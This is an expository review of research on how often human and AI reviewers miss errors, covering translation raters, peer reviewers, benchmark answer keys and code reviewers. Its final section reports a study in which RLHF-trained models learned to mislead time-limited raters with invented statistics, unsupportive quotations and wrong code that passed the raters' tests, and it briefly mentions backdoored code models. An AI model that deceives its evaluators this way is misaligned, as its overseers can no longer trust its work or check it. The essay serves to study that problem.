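Careful professionals don't agree much more, however. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied professional translators who regularly do MQM work. When they compared two translators' marks character by character, with half credit for a different severity, F1 was only 0.31 to 0.35. (This measure is stricter about boundaries than the looser one for the hotels, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

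Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an error. In Freitag and colleagues' study, raters of Chinese translations scored similar sets of work, but the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.3 points and the most lenient gave 3.5. The strictest rater may have found more errors or just had a lower threshold for marking them.

### A second look

Raters also miss errors. Riley and colleagues gave some of the translators their own finished marks to review, without saying whose they were. This comes closest to isolating the effect of time, because the person, the text and the question stayed the same. The table shows what the translators did with every 100 existing marks when reviewing their own marks and when reviewing a colleague's.

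| | Own, from Chinese | Own, into German | Colleague's, from Chinese | Colleague's, into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 11 | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| Changed | 8 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Kept | 81 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
| New errors added | 30 | 41 | 59 | 55 |

On a second look at the Chinese texts, translators kept 89 of every 100 marks they had made, with or without changes, and added 30 more. Their first pass had therefore found about 75% of the errors they recognised by the end, compared with about 69% for German. The true detection rates were probably lower, because a second look can miss errors too.

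Most of the marks the translators added seem to have been real errors, because translators who had worked separately agreed more after reviewing marks than before. On the Chinese texts, for example, F1 rose from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37. The translators also agreed more often about which of two translations was better. They may still have added some marks only because the task invited them to look for more.

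A colleague added more error marks than the original translator did and also deleted more, so extra time is not the only thing that helps. A fresh reader may notice errors that the first reader has grown used to, or may just apply different standards, which would also explain the extra deletions.

An AI model can provide the first set of marks more cheaply. Translators who started from AI marks took 12% less time on the Chinese texts and 2% less on the German ones than when they started from nothing. Their final marks also generally agreed better with those that people had already reviewed. But translators might accept the AI's mistakes, so Riley and colleagues tested them by mixing randomly placed false errors in with a human rater's marks. One translator left 79% of the false errors unchanged, while the average was 13% in the Chinese texts and 25% in the German ones.

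*JuICE* (2026) used AI models to find errors that people had overlooked in 1,050 AI-written stories, ideas and pieces of advice. Two native speakers and two AI models marked cultural and language errors in each text. The native speakers then checked the marks and kept an error found by a model only if both accepted it. The final set has 7,470 errors, or about 7.1 per text, compared with an average of 2.26 per text found by people. Even if 2.26 is the average for one person and the two never marked the same error, more than a third of the errors came only from the models. Some of these may be false alarms that the native speakers accepted too readily, as some of Riley and colleagues' translators did.

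In later tests on the finished set, none of the AI models found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. People were better than the models at noticing details that were factually plausible but culturally wrong. For example, one text set in Indonesia described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

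## Experts checking papers and exam questions

In the translation experiments, professionals produced much better rankings than crowd workers using the same form, but experts also miss errors. Before a journal publishes a paper, its editors usually ask two or three researchers in the same field to read it and report its faults, a process called peer review. Medical journals have tested their reviewers with planted errors since the 1990s, and the reviewers missed most of them.

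### Planted errors in medical papers

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues added weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of these weaknesses. Making reviewers sign their reports didn't change how many errors they found, and neither did hiding who had written the paper. Signing gives reviewers little reason to be more careful, because it mainly exposes them to an author's anger at a harsh report, and few authors complain that a reviewer missed something.

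*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer got the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

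Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a way of assigning patients to treatments that could favour one group. The researchers warn editors especially about errors in the context of a study. A reviewer can find biased randomisation by reading the methods section, but may need to know or look up other research to see a problem with the context.

Reviewers also differed a good deal in how many errors they caught. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If all reviewers had been equally good and each catch had been independent of the others, chance would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. A journal that consults several reviewers should therefore catch more errors than the average reviewer does. Three reviewers who each independently catch 29% of errors would together catch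 64%, though real reviewers probably miss many of the same ones.

The reviewers had far more time than Google's contract raters. Untrained reviewers in a BMJ trial spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper, and trained ones spent 117, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an analysis of earlier trials.

Training made little difference to how many errors reviewers found, whether they attended in person or worked through a package on their own. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7, based on 418 people. These figures probably come from the same BMJ trial, since its paper with the fewest reviewers also had 418.

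### Stopping at the fatal flaw

A review may list fewer errors than the reviewer noticed. Richard Smith, a former BMJ editor, recalled putting eight errors into a paper and sending it to 300 reviewers, none of whom spotted more than five. One of them replied in a letter to Times Higher Education, saying they had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. Stopping there was reasonable, because finding another error is of little use to anyone once there are good grounds for rejecting a paper.

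Early stopping probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors, though. Reviewers who don't recommend rejection have more reason to list all the faults, because the authors may still be able to fix them. But in Schroter and colleagues' trial, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with more than 60% of the other group.

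Other readers can do even worse. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

### Checklists and AI reviewers

A narrower task may help more than general training. In a trial by Chauvin and colleagues (2019), early-career researchers learned to use COBPeer, a tool for checking whether reports of clinical trials contain the necessary information. They were more likely to detect inadequate reporting than the journals' usual reviewers were. But checking whether a paper explains how patients were assigned to treatments is easier than judging whether the method was sound. The tool must also do more than remind people that a checklist exists, because Cochrane found that reminder emails to reviewers probably have little or no effect on how complete published reports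 are.

Researchers have also tested AI models on planted errors. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, a review from January 2025, describes a test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors, about as many as human reviewers. With so few errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%. In another test, on 15 short medical articles, GPT-4 missed major problems, such as titles that didn't match the contents, and concentrated on typing errors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current models. A fair comparison with human reviewers would also count false alarms.

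### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts have also missed errors in the answer keys of AI tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question is to translate Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another is how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

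For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models had failed to answer it. This keeps out easy questions, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and reviewers see only the questions that models fail. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions also remain, because the models' answers rarely match the wrong official ones. The reviewers then receive about 240 questions, of which about 21% have wrong answers, up from 5% of those submitted.

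Reviewers needed to be especially careful with such a set, but their instructions allowed three to five minutes per question. They didn't have to fully check the author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. An expert in the right speciality may spot a mistake in that time, but many of these questions would take even an expert much longer to solve.

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions using human review and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

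Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answers to 15.4% of the public questions. They also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a rate of 18%. Counting every question that even one expert objected to would have raised this to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure.

| Checked by | Subjects | What counted as a problem | Share |
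|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology, chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading according to published research | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, health | At least one expert objected | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry, health | Experts disagreed with the answer after several reviews | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | All | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |

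The team argues for using several reviewers because a single expert may object wrongly. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed an answer but that others had overlooked. Some questions came from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. These are good reasons to think 29% is too high. But a panel can also dismiss a sound objection if only one member knows the relevant research, so 18% could be too low.

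After releasing the exam, Phan and colleagues offered rewards for reporting errors and started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting. Even by their own estimate, roughly 385 of the 2,500 public answers were open to dispute.

### A more thorough check

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba rechecked the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning behind it, and AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then decided which questions to accept, and they accepted 668 unchanged. For many of the rest, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and another group of experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 that the researchers couldn't settle.

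Many revisions corrected only the reasoning or the notation, which need not change the official answer, so the other 73% of the exam can't all be counted as wrong. Scores from AI models give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions with a revised problem or answer, and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the unrevised questions stayed the same, the revised ones made up about 26% of the text-only questions (9.95 divided by 38.0). The scores of four other models give the same figure. Some of those revisions were minor, but some of the 689 unsettled questions may also have wrong answers.

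The results for biology and medicine are close to FutureHouse's. Among the questions in those subjects that failed the first check, 38.2% had a wrong answer. If the same share of questions failed the check in every subject, the ones with wrong answers make up about 28% of all biology and medicine questions.

One corrected question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked how often the main model should accept the drafts if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two might run slightly different calculations on the chip. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, since in theory identical models assign identical probabilities.

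The original answer sounds more knowledgeable than the corrected one, and a reviewer with five minutes could easily have accepted it. It may even have been right about real hardware, in which case the fault was in the question, which didn't make clear whether it was about theory or practice.

Zhai and colleagues treat the models' higher scores on the revised questions as evidence that the corrections are sound. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy much better. Both changes would be expected if the model had often been right and the official answer wrong. But the experts had seen models' answers while deciding, and scores would also rise if those answers persuaded them to make wrong corrections.

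Correcting the errors barely changed the ranking of seven models. Their order stayed the same, except that two models that had tied on the original exams were 0.6 points apart on the corrected ones. As in the translation contests, a test with many errors could still rank systems sensibly. The errors matter more to someone who wants to measure how much a model knows or train one on the official answers.

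### Half an hour without the knowledge

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had expertise but little time. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and tested it on skilled people from other fields who had plenty of time. These non-experts spent more than half an hour per question on average, with free use of the web, and got only 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts in the subject got 65%, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards.

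Pang and colleagues' untimed readers did far better in a few minutes per question because the story contained everything they needed. The people who attempted GPQA could find relevant pages online but often couldn't have known which facts applied or how to combine them. If an employer gave a contract rater 30 minutes instead of three to check a chatbot's physics, the rater might catch many more wrong dates and names, but not many more mistakes in the physics.

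### Errors that survive a second expert

In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers document their datasets. An expert in the relevant area of AI read each of 100 conference papers and recorded details such as whether people or AI models had labelled the data. A second expert then reviewed these records and corrected any mistakes, a common practice called quality assurance.

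When the researchers re-examined 100 of the records using outputs from GPT-4.1 mini, they found that 26% were still wrong. The experts had often overlooked small details, and many of the errors were human labels recorded as the work of an AI model. The automatic ratings contained similar mistakes.

With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 18% and 35%. The re-examination also used an AI model's answers, which adds uncertainty. These answers may have drawn attention to real errors, but they could also have led people to change correct records, and they wouldn't have helped people find errors that the model made too. Some papers were unclear about who had labelled the data, so experts could read them carefully and still disagree.

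If the 26% figure is about right, either the first experts made many mistakes or the second experts missed most of them. The share of records still wrong is the original error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the second expert misses. To leave 26% of records wrong, the original error rate must have been 52% if the second expert caught half of the errors, or 32.5% if the second expert caught only one in five.

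The second expert saw the first one's answer and may have accepted it when it looked plausible instead of searching the paper again. An employer can avoid this by having both experts answer separately and then compare their answers, as Zhai and colleagues did with their two teams. That costs more because both experts must do the whole job.

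## Code reviewers and planted bugs

Software teams usually have a second programmer read each change to a program before accepting it, a practice called code review. Code reviewers have an advantage over people who check papers or exam questions because they can run the code, but a run tests only the inputs that the reviewer thinks to try. In two experiments, experienced programmers missed at least half of the planted faults, though they typically spent over half an hour on each program.

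### Reviewing without AI

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. Some of these allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the website carries it out. None of the developers found all seven holes, and the more experienced ones weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed in how readily they reported problems as well as in how well they could spot them.

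In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly, then reviewed it again after a specific prompt. The prompt helped some of them find the flaw, but many still missed it if the code didn't suggest a familiar kind of attack. A warning about one type of flaw gives reviewers something definite to look for, unlike the general warnings in the Moses experiments.

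There is less evidence on how reading time affects detection. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which reviewers who looked at the faulty lines for longer found more bugs. Looking longer may have helped, but people also look longer at a line once they suspect it. The paper also cites a study in which people took about as long to review code with faulty logic as code with correct logic, so an error doesn't seem to slow readers down by itself.

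In an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 programmers and students, reviewers were more likely to find a bug if it was in one of the first files they inspected.

### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

OpenAI uses contractors' ratings to train ChatGPT, so it needs to know how many bugs the contractors miss. McAleese and colleagues (2024) compared contractors with CriticGPT, an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the AI results are now mainly of historical interest, but the results for people are less likely to be out of date.

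A contractor inserted a bug into a short piece of Python code that ChatGPT had written. One function, for example, was supposed to produce n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced the working code with a shorter expression that repeats a single list n times, so anything added to one list appears in all of them. Someone who runs the function and looks at the output will still see n empty lists.

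The contractor then described the bug as though they had caught it in a review. Other contractors, from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline items, though they declined only 4%. They spent a median of about 50 minutes per item, whereas Wen and colleagues' experiment allowed at most ten minutes per program. The altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, or perhaps 40 to 50 lines of code, so reviewers had time to read every line repeatedly.

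Contractors scored the reviews four at a time without knowing who or what had written them. They rated each review from 1 to 7 on how clearly it identified the planted bug. Nobody scored their own review.

The contractors caught roughly a quarter of the planted bugs and CriticGPT caught about 85%, though these are estimates from a published chart that has no exact figures. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the contractors. If anything, the choice of bugs put the AI reviewers at a disadvantage, because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that an AI had missed at least once. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs that people had planted the same way.

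### Why 50 minutes wasn't enough

After reading the contractors' reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three main reasons for the missed bugs, ranked by their own judgment rather than by a separate experiment. The most important was that people working without AI wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The second was that reviewers lacked specialised knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library. The least important was that some bugs were very hard to find.

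Short reviews may leave out problems that the reviewers noticed. Like a peer reviewer who stops after finding a fatal flaw, a contractor may report one serious problem and consider the job done. If that problem was already in ChatGPT's code, the review gets no credit for catching the planted bug. The contractors' detection rate might have been higher if someone had asked them about each suspicious line.

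More time would do little to help a reviewer who doesn't know how a library should behave and doesn't realise they need to look it up. But the experiment can't rule out an effect of time, because nobody reviewed the same code under a shorter limit. The contractors might have caught even fewer bugs in ten minutes. Even so, the results show that employers can't assume a high detection rate just because reviewers have plenty of time and some experience.

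### Longer lists and invented bugs

A review that lists more problems is more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that both kinds of unhelpful comment were more common in the AI's reviews than in the contractors'. The AI's higher catch rate may therefore reflect a lower threshold for reporting problems as well as a better ability to spot errors.

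The researchers could adjust this readiness. They had CriticGPT produce 28 candidate reviews of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

score = r + k × n,

where r is a reward model's rating of the review, n is the number of passages it criticises and k is a bonus for each of them. Suppose one review criticises two passages and has a rating of 3.0, while another criticises five and has a rating of 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter review wins by 3.2 to 2.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 3.9 to 3.6. A larger bonus thus catches more real bugs but also lets through more false ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

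CriticGPT reviewed a program, written by ChatGPT, that was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT usefully pointed out this kind of mistake but overstated the seriousness of other issues in the code.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often edited them or added new ones. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. But their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

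That filtering was imperfect. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the AI had invented.

### Answers marked "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

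The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that critiques made people four times as likely to find a serious problem. McAleese and colleagues don't say what share of all the answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged half, the ones that contractors marked down would make up 12% of the total, twice the rate without critiques. If it flagged a quarter, they would make up 6%, the same as without critiques, and the critiques might only have directed people to the answers with serious problems.

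The 6% is also a poor estimate of how many "flawless" answers had serious problems, because the second contractor could miss them too. If second contractors caught half of these problems and raised no false alarms, about 12% of the answers had one. If they caught only a quarter, as with the planted bugs, 24% did. Some of the low ratings may instead have come from contractors who were stricter than the first.

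### Planted flaws in summaries

OpenAI tested AI critiques on summaries two years before CriticGPT. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had raters write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other raters then listed as many problems as they could. Some worked alone, and others could see up to eight AI critiques and copy any they agreed with.

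The passages were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, but raters had no time limit. Their instructions were to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

Raters found the planted flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with AI critiques. Both figures have a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the true improvement could plausibly be between about 4 and 32 points.

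The researchers also checked whether raters were accepting whatever the AI suggested. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 73% of the criticisms valid when raters worked alone and 71% when raters had the AI's help. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. These figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Raters took only a little longer with the AI's critiques, mainly because they wrote more.

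### When AI help didn't raise detection

AI critiques were less useful for difficult programming-contest problems. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions, one that passed the automatic tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and CriticGPT-style critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had generated many attempts at each problem to find a correct solution, but only one critique of each solution.

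In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested AI-assisted code review with 29 developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 human-written programs of 75 to 528 lines. Some of the problems were bugs, but most concerned structure or documentation. Developers reviewed some programs without help and others starting from a GPT-4 review. In a third condition, they got a review that listed every planted problem, prepared by the researchers but presented as AI-generated.

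| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The 50% figures are medians. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added very few. If people had found half of the problems on their own, and GPT-4's finds had been independent of theirs, together they would have found about 71%. Instead, developers mostly focused on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. In one case, GPT-4 missed that a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

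The developers reported more problems with GPT-4's help, but many of the extra ones were minor. The differences in time could be due to chance, and with only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the complete reviews didn't save time, presumably because developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing human reviewers an AI's review only after they have finished their own. This keeps the two searches separate, but it won't save time, and many companies adopt AI reviewers for that purpose.

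Some AI assistants may save reviewers time. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a trial with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. Faster reviews are only an improvement if engineers still catch as many bugs, and review time doesn't measure that.

### Reviewers who think AI wrote the code

Telling people that an AI wrote some code can make them look at it longer. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool. They swapped the labels between participants, so some people saw a line with the label and others saw the same line without it.

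Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, with the largest increase on more complex passages. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, didn't change. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many of them participants found. The extra time may have helped participants find faults, or they may have reread the same lines and still missed them.

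People's choice of code can also depend on who they think wrote it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 Master's students and 14 professionals two proposed fixes for each of four real security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, and all passed the relevant tests. After participants chose, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two fixes, and let them choose again.

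Some participants switched to the fix they believed a person had written, and a few admitted this bias, but most ignored the information about authorship. Participants had at most 75 minutes for the whole task, or about nine minutes per fix. They preferred fixes that seemed correct, came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw, and looked easy to install. A clear explanation helps a reviewer check a fix, but it can also make a faulty fix more convincing.

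### AI as the main reviewer

People don't review much of the code that AI now writes. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, on GitHub. Most pull requests written by AI received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing for the rest. People were more likely to give direct feedback on pull requests written by people than on those written by AI.

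An AI reviews every pull request at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that by October 2025 this reviewer was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Unlike CriticGPT, it can run code and look through the rest of the program. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

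The developers accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want it to comment only when this quantity is positive, and the larger the better:

p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm),

where p is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose fixing a bug early saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes and a false alarm costs another ten minutes in distraction and lost trust. The comment is worth making if p is above about 21%. If fixing the bug saves only ten minutes, p must be above 75%. By this reasoning, an AI reviewer should stay silent about many small problems that it suspects.

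A comment that leads to a change was probably useful, but counting such comments doesn't measure how many bugs the AI reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues did test how many bugs it could find, but only with bugs that people had already confirmed. The same underlying model also writes code for OpenAI, and it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The reviewer's comments led to changes slightly less often when the model had written the code (46%) than when a person had (53%). The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both, but warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

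Measuring an AI's false alarms requires reliable gold labels. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an experiment by Jin and Chen, who had reported that AI reviewers rejected many more correct programs when asked to explain and fix the code as well as judge it. When asked to do all three, Jin and Chen's AI reviewers rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, and Farrag's rejected 20.3%. But the software for checking the labels had never run the tests in one of the sets of problems, and some of the apparent false alarms were real bugs. With corrected labels, Farrag's false alarm rate fell to 5.9%, or 3.7% when the AI gave only a verdict.

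AI reviewers can also lack specialised knowledge, as OpenAI's contractors did. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with five planted bugs each, including some that broke only the conventions of a particular industry. AI reviewers caught some bugs in every attempt and others in none. They could detect a program that taxed all income at a single rate, because the arithmetic looked suspicious. But when a program used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known values, the AI criticised an assumption about sorting and declared the calculation correct in all five attempts.

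Mistakes that escape review should lead to more repairs later, though those repairs are hard to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had set a target of doubling its output. Programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than within a week of their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The study could not match fixes to the changes they repaired, so it offers only weak evidence that the AI-written code was no more faulty than the rest.

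## Training an AI against time-limited judges

A code reviewer who misses a bug usually lets through only that bug, but if a developer trains an AI model on the reviewer's verdicts, the model may learn to write more bugs of the kind that reviewers miss.

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether this happens. They trained small models with RLHF and had people judge answers the models gave before and after training. Raters approved far more of the wrong answers given after training, but critics who later examined the code found other possible reasons for the increase.

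### Correctness, ratings and the training signal

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works on every input. The human rating is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training signal is the score the model receives during training, usually from a reward model.

A model can learn to raise the training signal without becoming more accurate, which researchers call reward hacking. This is often easy to notice. One earlier model, trained to maximise an automatic score for summaries, wrote summaries that people could barely read. Reward hacking that also fools people is more dangerous, but it should be harder to learn because the model receives only the training signal and never interacts with the raters.

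### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

For the reading task, the researchers took questions from QuALITY, the test on long stories and articles, and kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. For the programming task, another model wrote Python solutions to problems from the APPS collection.

For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so the researchers watched how programmers checked them. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at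 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

Thirty-five readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question, with the text on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who agreed with everything and programmers whose verdicts looked like ChatGPT's. Each task had 250 questions. Raters never saw the same question twice and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

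Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers who said they were certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. Those who said they were fairly sure earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who said they were unsure earned $2 either way. A programmer who was only guessing could therefore expect $5 on average by claiming to be certain, but only $2 by saying they were unsure. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the confidence ratings mean little, but the raters had a financial reason to look for errors.

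### More approval, but no more right answers

After training, raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers' correctness barely changed. The table shows the false approval rate and the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

| Task and training signal | False approval, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
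| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare errors on the same questions. Each rate is probably based on about 100 questions and could be off by ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain increases of 18 to 24 points. Nine of the ten programmers and more than 70% of the readers gave more wrong verdicts on the trained model's answers.

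Greater leniency can't fully explain the first row. About half of the reading model's answers were right, so someone who approved all of them would be wrong about half the time. These readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which means they approved wrong answers more readily than right ones.

The readers weren't much better than chance even before training. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words. Someone reading four words a second would get through about a fifth of that in three minutes.

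The raters' effort did not fall after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### How the wrong answers got through

Before training, the reading model's bad arguments often had obvious flaws. One defended option A at the start and option B by the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one, the model made up statistics to argue that free online access to journals would bring publishers more money. The rater agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

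The model also quoted real passages that didn't support its answer, so a reader who found the quotation in the text still had to read the surrounding text to see whether it supported the answer. To reject an invented quotation, a reader had to make sure it appeared nowhere in the text. Both checks are hard to complete in three minutes.

Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. The later programs also had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters found them harder to read and relied more on testing.

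In one problem, each person in a cinema queue pays for a 25-rouble ticket with a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The cashier starts with no money, and the program has to work out whether everyone can get change. The original model's program looked up earlier people in the queue without first checking that they existed, and a rater easily spotted the mistake. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided this mistake and passed five tests from the rater.

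In another case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote, and the original model's program did not.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. On the reading task, raters often said they were unsure, because the training had rewarded correct choices but not good explanations. These results suggest that the imperfect signal caused the misleading answers, and that reinforcement learning alone doesn't produce them to the same extent.

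The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity instead of its output. Their method did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger.

### Stories cut short

When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran the reading experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The researchers looked through the original code for the reason.

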